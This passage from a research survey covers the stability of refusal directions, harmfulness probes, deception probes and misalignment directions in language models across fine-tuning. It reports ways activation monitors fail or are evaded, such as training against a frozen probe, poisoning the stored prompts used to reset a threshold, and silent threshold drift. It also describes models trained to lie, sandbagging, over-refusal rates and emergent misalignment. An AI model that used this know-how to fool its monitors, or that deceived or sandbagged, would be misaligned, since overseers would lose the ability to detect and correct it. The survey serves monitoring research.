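A cosine near 1 means that a fine-tuned model's refusal direction is close to the original's, which is a sign of safety only to the extent that the original was safe. The models in the two penalty studies began with ASRs between about 6% and 19%, so staying close to the original model was almost the same goal as staying safe. Mistral-7B-Instruct began at 52.1%, and it still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests after distillation that preserved its refusal direction almost perfectly.

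Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It complied with few harmful requests but refused 72.4% of the benign OR-Bench prompts, and distillation also preserved this over-refusal. Plain fine-tuning reduced over-refusal to 11.1% but raised ASR to 38.3%. Making Llama more helpful or Mistral safer would require changing some of the original model's behaviour.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw the same limit with SafeLoRA, which constrains weights instead of activations. It projects fine-tuning updates onto directions estimated from the difference between a chat model and its base model. In one Mistral run, projecting all the updates lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 77.5% to 50.4%, roughly the original level. On Llama, a milder setting lowered average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%.

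Neither penalty study reports over-refusal, and good task scores don't rule it out. In the replay experiment, Mistral's average code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 for all four kinds of training, while over-refusal ranged from 3.9% to 66.4%. The low ASRs under ProCon and RefusalGuard could also come with high over-refusal.

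## Harmful-content probes applied to later checkpoints

A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may still represent them differently from benign ones, so a probe on its activations might catch requests the model no longer refuses. A probe fitted at an earlier checkpoint can fail on a later one because the later model has lost the information, because it encodes the information in another direction, or because the probe's scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Each failure needs a different repair, and comparing three versions of the probe shows which failure has occurred.

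### Lost information and moved information

The first version is the frozen probe with its old threshold. The second keeps the old weights but resets the threshold so that the probe again flags a chosen share of benign prompts at the later checkpoint. The third is refitted, with new weights learned from labelled prompts.

Suppose that probe scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what four changes would do if activations vary equally in every direction.

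| Change | Angle | Frozen AUROC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged | Harmful flagged after reset | Harmful flagged after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0° | 0.983 | 9% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0° | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% | 75% |
| Direction turns by 60° | 60° | 0.856 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Separation halves | 0° | 0.856 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

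As in the toy model, a constant shift moves harmful and benign prompts equally, so it changes neither AUROC nor the angle between difference-in-means directions. But when all scores rise by 1, nine times as many benign prompts cross the threshold. The angle between probe weights may also stay the same, because a refitted probe can cancel the shift by changing only its intercept $b$.

The last two rows differ only after the refit, which recovers the information if it has moved but not if it has been lost. Smaller rotations do much less damage. A 30-degree rotation would lower AUROC only to 0.967, which helps explain why Tsatsos's probes kept working after rotations of 17 to 35 degrees. However, the same rotation would reduce the share of harmful prompts flagged at a 1% false-positive rate from 75% to 61%, so a small drop in AUROC can matter for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

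### Thresholds that fail while AUROC holds

Shire and Kim tested this on real updates. Their first group contained six pairs of base and instruct models, plus the update from the Llama-3 8B base model to Llama-3.1 8B. They also tested two of these pairs on a second dataset, which made nine comparisons. The second group had four new releases of instruct models and five single steps of post-training. For each pair, they chose the layer where the probe worked best on the old model and kept that layer, the probe and the threshold fixed.

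The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group and two of the nine in the second. It fell by over 90% in one other comparison. The table gives examples, with the ratio of new to old false-positive rate averaged over 1,000 splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | False-positive ratio | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
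| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3 8B base to Llama-3.1 8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The Mistral-7B-Instruct update is the most dangerous case. After it, the probe missed far more harmful prompts but also raised fewer false alarms, so users would have had little reason to complain.

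The OLMo results resemble those for refusal, where the direction changed little after SFT. But the step from base to SFT also changed the input from raw text to a chat format, so training may not account for the whole shift. The two groups also differ in prompt format, so their failure counts aren't evidence that updates to instruct models are inherently less likely to make probes fail.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on different datasets and measured how far the average benign activation moved, after dividing each coordinate by its original spread. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it had moved 51 units at 88 degrees to the probe's direction, which amounts to about 2 units along that direction. With Alpaca, it moved 29 units, almost none of it along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after safety training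 and 1.6 times after Alpaca. The total distance moved and the nearly perpendicular angle are therefore both poor guides to how much the false-positive rate rises.

The simplest check is to run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many the old probe flags. Across 156 comparisons at different layers, this caught 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised an alarm in 11% of the other cases. A rule triggered by an AUROC drop of 0.05 or an AUROC below 0.70 caught only 2% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved.

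### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first group. The reset needs no new labels, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts on the original model and 35% on the updated model after the reset. Before the reset, it flagged 79% on the updated model, which hid this small loss.

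Another repair re-estimates the average and spread of each coordinate, which the probe uses to standardise its input. This worked reasonably well when the new prompts were half harmful and half benign, like the original training set, but on traffic that was only 1% harmful, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times the target. The original average lay about halfway between the two classes. The new one lies close to the benign average, so subtracting it gives ordinary benign prompts the scores that borderline prompts used to get.

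A reset also depends on the stored prompts being benign. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored highly, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. They also trained updates to lower the probe's scores on a single category of harm. For one of the three categories, both the AUROC rule and a check on benign scores missed three of the five updates. Testing on a separate set of labelled harmful prompts from each category detected the loss, so monitoring requires some harmful prompts even if the reset doesn't.

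### Updates that lower AUROC

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after up to twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons. LoRA caused a drop that large in 43% of comparisons, and QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a quantized model, in 54%. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the drop came from the training and not from how the adapter was run.

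How often AUROC fell also depended on the type of probe. Across all the updates, it fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness probes, and 8% for probes that distinguish the unsafe prompts in XSTest from safe ones that resemble them.

Duan then refitted probes on the updated models. In 42 comparisons, refitting recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. Most of the information had therefore moved to a direction that the frozen probe didn't use.

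Shire and Kim found smaller losses. Their LoRA runs lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. They don't explain the gap, but differences in measurement could matter. Duan uses the last token of the prompt at six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim average over tokens and use the old probe's best layer. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token and chose the layer again, the update from OLMo-2 base to SFT lowered AUROC by 0.048 instead of raising it slightly.

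Even the stability of the XSTest probes may not generalize. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also tested frozen probes on XSTest. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on a few hundred refusal examples lowered the probes' AUROC by roughly 8 to 10 points, and one LoRA update to Qwen2.5-7B lowered it by 8.1 points. Probes that used relative representations lost much less. These representations describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, and those similarities stay the same if training rotates all the activations together.

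### Detecting harm in a model that no longer refuses

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving harmful and benign prompts easy to separate with a probe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 harmful requests and answers. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from over 90% to zero. A probe from the original model still separated harmful from benign prompts, with an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942 on new prompts across four depths and three training runs.

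Some of that ranking may come from vocabulary, since a classifier that used only the words of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.813. The old threshold also worked badly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and benign prompts classified correctly) of 0.602, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts raised balanced accuracy to 0.713.

The scores had mostly moved in the opposite direction from those in the Mistral base-to-instruct update. In a test with 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, some probes had an accuracy of 0.33, the same as a probe that never flags anything. After a reset, accuracy in OLMo-2 7B was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but only 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. These figures are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues had fitted the probes on the same prompts. Resetting can also make probes worse when there is little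 to repair. It lowered balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 points on a Llama model with benign fine-tuning.

A high AUROC after an attack doesn't show that safety training has survived. Lee and colleagues fitted fresh probes on three base models and their safety-trained versions. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained ones. Probes could already separate most of these prompts before safety training, so they could still do so after an attack had undone it.

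Guo and colleagues reach a related conclusion about benign fine-tuning, using interventions instead of probes. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until its attack success rate (ASR) was zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the ASR to 85.7% in a version trained on 256 safety examples and to 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered these figures to 34.9% and 2.1% without changing any weights.

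The opening phrase adds no information about harm, so this fits the idea that fine-tuning damaged the link between recognising harm and refusing. But it is weak evidence that recognition survived, because the same phrase could also make a model refuse benign requests.

Their patching result needs care too. They measured the margin

$$m = \max_{t\in\text{refusal words}} z_t - \max_{t\in\text{compliance words}} z_t,$$

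where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the first word of the reply. Copying the final-layer activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer, so the copied activation almost completely determines the first word. A figure near 100% was to be expected wherever in the network the damage occurred.

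### Training a model against its probe

A frozen probe is least reliable when training optimises against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models to lower the scores of harmfulness probes. When the probes were frozen, the training loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour.

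In other runs, the researchers kept updating the probes during training. New linear probes fitted to the resulting models detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. The classes were still linearly separable. However, each figure comes from whichever layer worked best, so the results don't show that the information stayed in the same place.

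### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If the information has moved, one can repair a frozen probe without labels by learning how the activations changed. The researcher runs the same prompts through both checkpoints and fits an affine map, as Pan and colleagues did, but in the reverse direction, from new activations to old:

$$x_{\text{old}}\approx A x_{\text{new}}+c .$$

The old probe then scores the mapped activation. Expanding that score shows what the repair does:

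$$w^\top(Ax_{\text{new}}+c)+b=(A^\top w)^\top x_{\text{new}}+(w^\top c+b).$$

Applying the original probe $w$ to the mapped activations is equivalent to applying a new linear probe, with weights $A^\top w$ and a new intercept, to the later activations. The map can recover information that has moved only if the later activations still contain it.

This kind of realignment repaired all 111 comparisons in which Duan judged a repair necessary. The standard was lenient, requiring a repair to recover only half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the harmfulness probes ended with AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. When Duan shuffled the pairs to match each old activation with the wrong new one, realignment made the probes much worse, so its success depended on learning how individual activations had moved.

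Shire and Kim tested whether realignment also repairs the threshold, using two versions of the map. Ridge regression allows any matrix $A$ but penalises large entries. A Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections. AUROC was acceptable before realignment and remained so with both maps. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons across their two groups of updates and their own fine-tuned models. With Procrustes, this happened in 13 of the 27.

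One possible reason is that regression tends to shrink predictions towards the average. If it reduced the spread of benign scores by 10%, a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts would flag only 0.5%, even if the ranking were perfect. Shire and Kim's own tests of this explanation gave mixed results. There is also very little data for such a large map. For 4,096-dimensional activations, $A$ has 16.8 million entries, but 1,000 prompts supply only 4.1 million numbers to fit, so the penalty has to determine the rest. Whatever the cause, the threshold needs checking again after realignment.

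### When the coordinates themselves change

The updates discussed so far were fairly short or started from a closely related model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports much faster decay in small models whose training continued, with frozen probes falling to near chance within 1,500 steps. Probes moved between models with different random seeds performed at chance in all six pairs.

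An affine map fitted on unlabelled pairs restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, which shows that a probe can fail completely while the information it detects remains intact. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or mixing the coordinates along roughly 16 to 64 directions. These probes detected the content of a text rather than its harmfulness, so safety probes may decay at a different rate.

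Principal angles can be large even when a model's behavior has not changed. Suppose training multiplies every activation by a rotation matrix $Q$, and later layers adjust to compensate. The model behaves exactly as before, but a subspace with basis $U$ now has basis $QU$, which could be at almost any angle to the original. The angle of more than 80 degrees that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured between pretraining seeds could therefore come largely from the choice of coordinates.

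If the change is a pure rotation $Q$, we can estimate $Q$ and compare the new subspace with $QU$ instead of $U$. Stretching makes this harder because difference-in-means directions and probe weights transform differently. If $x_{\text{new}}=Mx_{\text{old}}$, a difference-in-means vector $r$ becomes $Mr$, while probe weights $w$ must become $M^{-\top}w$ to keep every prompt's score the same.

For example, suppose the difference-in-means direction $r$ and the probe weights $w$ are both $(1,1)$, and training doubles the first coordinate of the activations. The difference-in-means direction becomes $(2,1)$, and the probe that gives the same scores as before becomes $(0.5,1)$. The two have turned 18 degrees in opposite directions, so they are now 37 degrees apart, although no information has been lost. A study that uses a difference-in-means direction at one checkpoint and probe weights at the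 next could mistake this rescaling for drift in the safety subspace.

The prompts used to fit the map also matter. If a researcher fits it on the harmful and benign prompts used to extract the subspace, the map can turn the new direction back onto the old one and hide the drift being measured. Fitting it on ordinary text avoids this, but activations on such text may vary little along a refusal direction, leaving the map poorly determined along the direction where accuracy matters most.

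It is therefore sensible to fit the map on varied text, test it on new text, and report the angles before and after alignment. For a short fine-tune, the map may predict the old activations only slightly better than the unaligned new activations do, in which case the raw angles are probably adequate. For long training runs or different seeds, a large raw angle is weak evidence of a change in safety. Extracting each model's refusal direction and ablating it in that model tests the mechanism without requiring the models to share coordinates.

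## Truthfulness, deception and misalignment directions over training

A model can refuse every harmful request and still lie to its users or give them reckless advice. Monitors for these failures have to use directions for truthfulness, deception or general misalignment. The most direct evidence on how training affects these directions is for truthfulness, which one study compared with refusal in the same models.

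### Truth directions carry over better than refusal directions

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it: the official Instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning. Neither was trained from the other, so the comparison doesn't follow a single run from SFT to Instruct.

The study computed each model's truthfulness direction as the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at layer 12 and the last token. The directions from all three models were very similar, although the study shows their cosine similarities only as a heatmap, without numbers.

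They then ran two transfer tests on six sets of statements, each time extracting the direction from five sets and testing it on the sixth. The first test used the base model's direction as a frozen probe on the Instruct model's activations. The probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of Instruct's own probe to 3.8 points above it.

The second test used the direction to change the model's answers, making it call false statements true and true statements false. For false statements, the score was

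$$\frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P},$$

where $P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the intervention, and $\tilde P$ is the same quantity afterwards. A score of 1 would mean that the model became certain the false statements were true. In the Instruct model, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, and Instruct's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. Mistral-7B gave similar results on both tests.

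The refusal directions behaved differently. Du, Li and colleagues extracted them from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, using Arditi and colleagues' selection method. In Llama, the base direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. The table shows how often the later models refused when the researchers ablated a direction on harmful prompts or added one on harmless prompts.

| Model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
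|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | Ablation | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | Addition | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Ablation | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Addition | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | Ablation | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | Addition | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | Ablation | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B Chat | Addition | 3% | 68% | 27% |

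The researchers conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers forward only to a limited extent. This describes Llama Instruct and Gemma fairly well. But ablating the base direction removed most of Qwen's refusals, and adding it made the Llama SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

### Different concepts or different prompts?

All the models read the same plain statements in the truthfulness tests, but each used its own chat template in the refusal tests. The three Llama refusal directions also came from different token positions. Formatting could therefore explain some of the low cosine similarity between them.

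Gemma is a partial control because its base and Instruct templates were nearly the same and both directions came from layer 23 at the last token. The base direction still had little effect on the Instruct model, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A more likely reason is that the base models could already do the truthfulness task but rarely refused. The base Llama refused only 21% of harmful prompts, and ablating its own "refusal direction" lowered this to 17%. In such a model, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts probably captures harmfulness and topic more than refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the chat model's refusal direction controls refusals in base Gemma, so extraction from the base model probably missed a mechanism that was already there.

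The results therefore don't show that concepts like truth persist while safety concepts change. Tsatsos's harmfulness probes also kept working when applied to the base models' successors. A fairer test would extract truth and safety directions with the same template and token position at every checkpoint, and contrast refused with answered prompts in the base model.

### When training changes what a model believes

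A frozen truth probe can also score worse because the model now represents different statements as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compared two ways of doing synthetic document fine-tuning, which implants beliefs by training a model on invented news articles, reports and similar texts. One trains the finished assistant directly. The other, which they call grafting, trains the base model and adds the resulting weight change to the assistant.

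Both methods made the assistants worse at telling whether people, companies and products unrelated to the documents were real or invented. The researchers measured this using the probability that a model completes a question about an entity with "real", and using linear truth probes fitted on unrelated facts. In a separate analysis, they used frozen probes from the unmodified assistant. The table shows averages over four implanted behaviours.

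| Model and measure | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B: gap in stated belief, real minus made-up | 87.4 points | 69.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B: gap on truth probes | 30.0 points | 18.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B: AUROC of frozen probe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: gap in stated belief, real minus made-up | 78.0 points | 66.1 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B: gap on truth probes | 28.6 points | 20.7 | 11.1 |
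| Llama-3.3-70B: AUROC of frozen probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In Qwen, the frozen probe's AUROC fell most where the model's answers had become most confused. The probe may have been correctly detecting the model's new beliefs, in which case the drop isn't evidence that the truth direction moved. A second round of training, meant to conceal the implanted behaviour, raised the frozen probe's AUROC back to 0.83 in the grafted models and 0.75 in the others.

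In Llama, direct training damaged the answers just as badly but hardly changed the frozen probe's AUROC. This can happen because the gap between the scores of true and false statements can shrink without changing how the statements rank. Statements unrelated to the training, such as the locations of well-known cities, are a better test of whether a truth direction has drifted.

### What deception probes detect

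A model can make a false statement by mistake, so researchers train deception probes on examples of deceptive and honest conduct. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. A fixed copy of GLM-4.7-Flash processes the record of an agent's work, and each probe scores that copy's activations on the agent's text. When a different model produced the record, the probes detect signs of deception in the text rather than in the agent's own activations.

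These probes can fail in a new setting even when the model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that might conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

The activations still contained the relevant information. Yoo and Skapars fitted new probes on examples from each test setting, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. The new probes reached AUROCs of 0.936 for the insider-trading reports and 0.869 for sandbagging.

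They then searched for a few components on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer. With about 15 components, its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. But the search needed labels from the test settings. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help, which suggests that the original probe relied on features specific to role-playing. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions of what activated them, without test labels, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662.

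Researchers who tracked the original probe's direction through training might mostly be measuring drift in role-play features. To measure drift in deception features, they would first need a subspace that detects deception in several settings at one checkpoint.

A search in late 2026 found no study that extracts a deception subspace at successive checkpoints and compares the results, so whether such a subspace persists through training appears to be untested. There is reason to doubt that it does. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC outside the training domain fell to 0.376, worse than chance, after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes.

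### Why truthfulness results are no substitute

A model can represent the truth while lying. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded models for telling allies the true bit and rivals the other one. In three training runs, Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals still recovered the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer. The probe may simply be reading a copy of the bit in the prompt, but the result shows that a persistent truth signal doesn't guarantee honesty.

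A second probe, fitted only on conversations with allies, had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Someone could easily conclude that training had erased or inverted the truth. The explanation is simpler. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, so the training labels can't show which one the probe has learned. With rivals, they are always opposite, and therefore

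$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

A score of 0.006 for truth is a score of 0.994 for the required answer.

The examples used to train the probe also changed its direction. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the ally-only and mixed probes from the same checkpoint was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, an angle of 54 to 58 degrees.

Refitting a probe can produce false drift even when the kind of example stays the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. On conversations with rivals, probes refitted only on conversations with allies had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. But freezing isn't always safer. When Jayabahu transferred a frozen probe to a task where Gemma had to work out the bit for itself, the probe's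 AUROC was as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Jayabahu also followed ally-only probes through three reinforcement learning runs on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' final-layer AUROC collapsed only when the model was lying to rivals almost every time, and the bit was still readable in the middle layers. Of these results, this comes closest to tracking deception over training, but it measures how well probes read the truth, not whether a deception subspace moves.

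### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after they fine-tuned it on code with hidden security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect after reinforcement learning too, and uses sparse autoencoders to identify "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" across 12 open models.

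*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations could reveal emergent misalignment during training. It used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between mean activations under system prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that discourage it, scaled to length one.

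They extracted these directions once, before fine-tuning. At each later checkpoint $k$, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts to get $\bar h^{(k)}$ and computed

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = d_t^\top\big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big).$$

This is an anchored comparison, so it assumes that the trait directions keep their meaning during training. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the geometry of personality traits is highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted fine-tunes, which gives some support for this assumption.

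For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning on three datasets it hadn't seen. Of these checkpoints, 217 were dangerous.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
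|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait shifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the trait shifts only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| "Evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. But the length of the whole shift alone ranked checkpoints well, partly because most of the safe checkpoints came from training on number sequences, which caused little misalignment and little drift.

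The researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, in a separate matched control, on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training produced 72% as much drift as dangerous training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen, but misalignment stayed below 0.5%. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was detecting something about the content of the training and not just the amount of drift.

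The monitor still depends heavily on its training examples. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues withheld all the harmful-advice datasets from its training, and 68.0% when they also withheld extreme sports. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that it hadn't been trained on, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before refitting and 16.4% afterward. It also failed on models already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

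The monitor also gives little warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before misalignment crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. Hallucinations may be an earlier signal. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found that they increased 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour during medical fine-tuning. They also increased during maths fine-tuning, but malicious behaviour didn't follow.

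### Looking for a turning point

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the moment when misalignment begins in the weights instead of the activations. They used a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and measured how sharply its path turned during training. If $v_t$ is one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$, the local cosine is

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

The two differences point from the vector's current position to its earlier and later positions, respectively. The local cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns by 90 degrees, and 1 if it reverses direction.

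The measure can also rise when training slows. Suppose the vector has stopped moving except for independent noise $e_t$ at each step. The two differences are then $e_{t-5}-e_t$ and $e_{t+5}-e_t$. Their shared term $-e_t$ accounts for half of each one's expected squared length, so the cosine is about 0.5 even though the underlying vector has not turned. Ignoring very small movements reduces this problem.

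According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition that coincided with misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The local cosine spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no match with the misalignment scores. The later phases had no similar spike, only many smaller peaks and troughs.

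The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems because the spike came from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores Rao and colleagues compare it with are labelled as coming from a larger, rank-32 adapter. They also measured misalignment only every 25 steps. The result casts doubt on the local cosine as a general warning sign, but a proper test would compare both measures in the same run, at the same steps and with several seeds.

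In Rao and colleagues' behavioural results, about 40 safe examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A change in geometry during the original runs could therefore just as easily have reflected answer length as misalignment.

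### One misalignment direction or several?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) claimed that models misaligned by different datasets converge on a similar direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If that were generally true, one direction could serve as a reference for many training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on more varied data, including versions of two datasets that presented the same content as code.

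| Model | Training datasets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
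| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The misalignment directions agree when the datasets share a conversational format but may not agree when the formats differ, so the original finding holds within a narrower range. Ablations in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice support this. Before ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

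Noisy estimates may explain some of the low cosines. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, which probably left fewer misaligned answers to extract a direction from. But sampling noise alone wouldn't readily explain why the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment, although that result comes from one pair of models at one layer.

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to questions that resemble the training data. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test question was from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. Questions closer to the training data drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They calculated this correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best layer for each model, so predictions for individual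 questions would be less accurate.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a compatible finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Narrow fine-tuning moved the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, especially when the two sets of prompts had overlapped before fine-tuning. A monitor built around one misalignment direction may therefore miss harm from a new kind of training data. Before using such a direction as an anchor, developers should check that it lowers misalignment in models trained on data in a different format.

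## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

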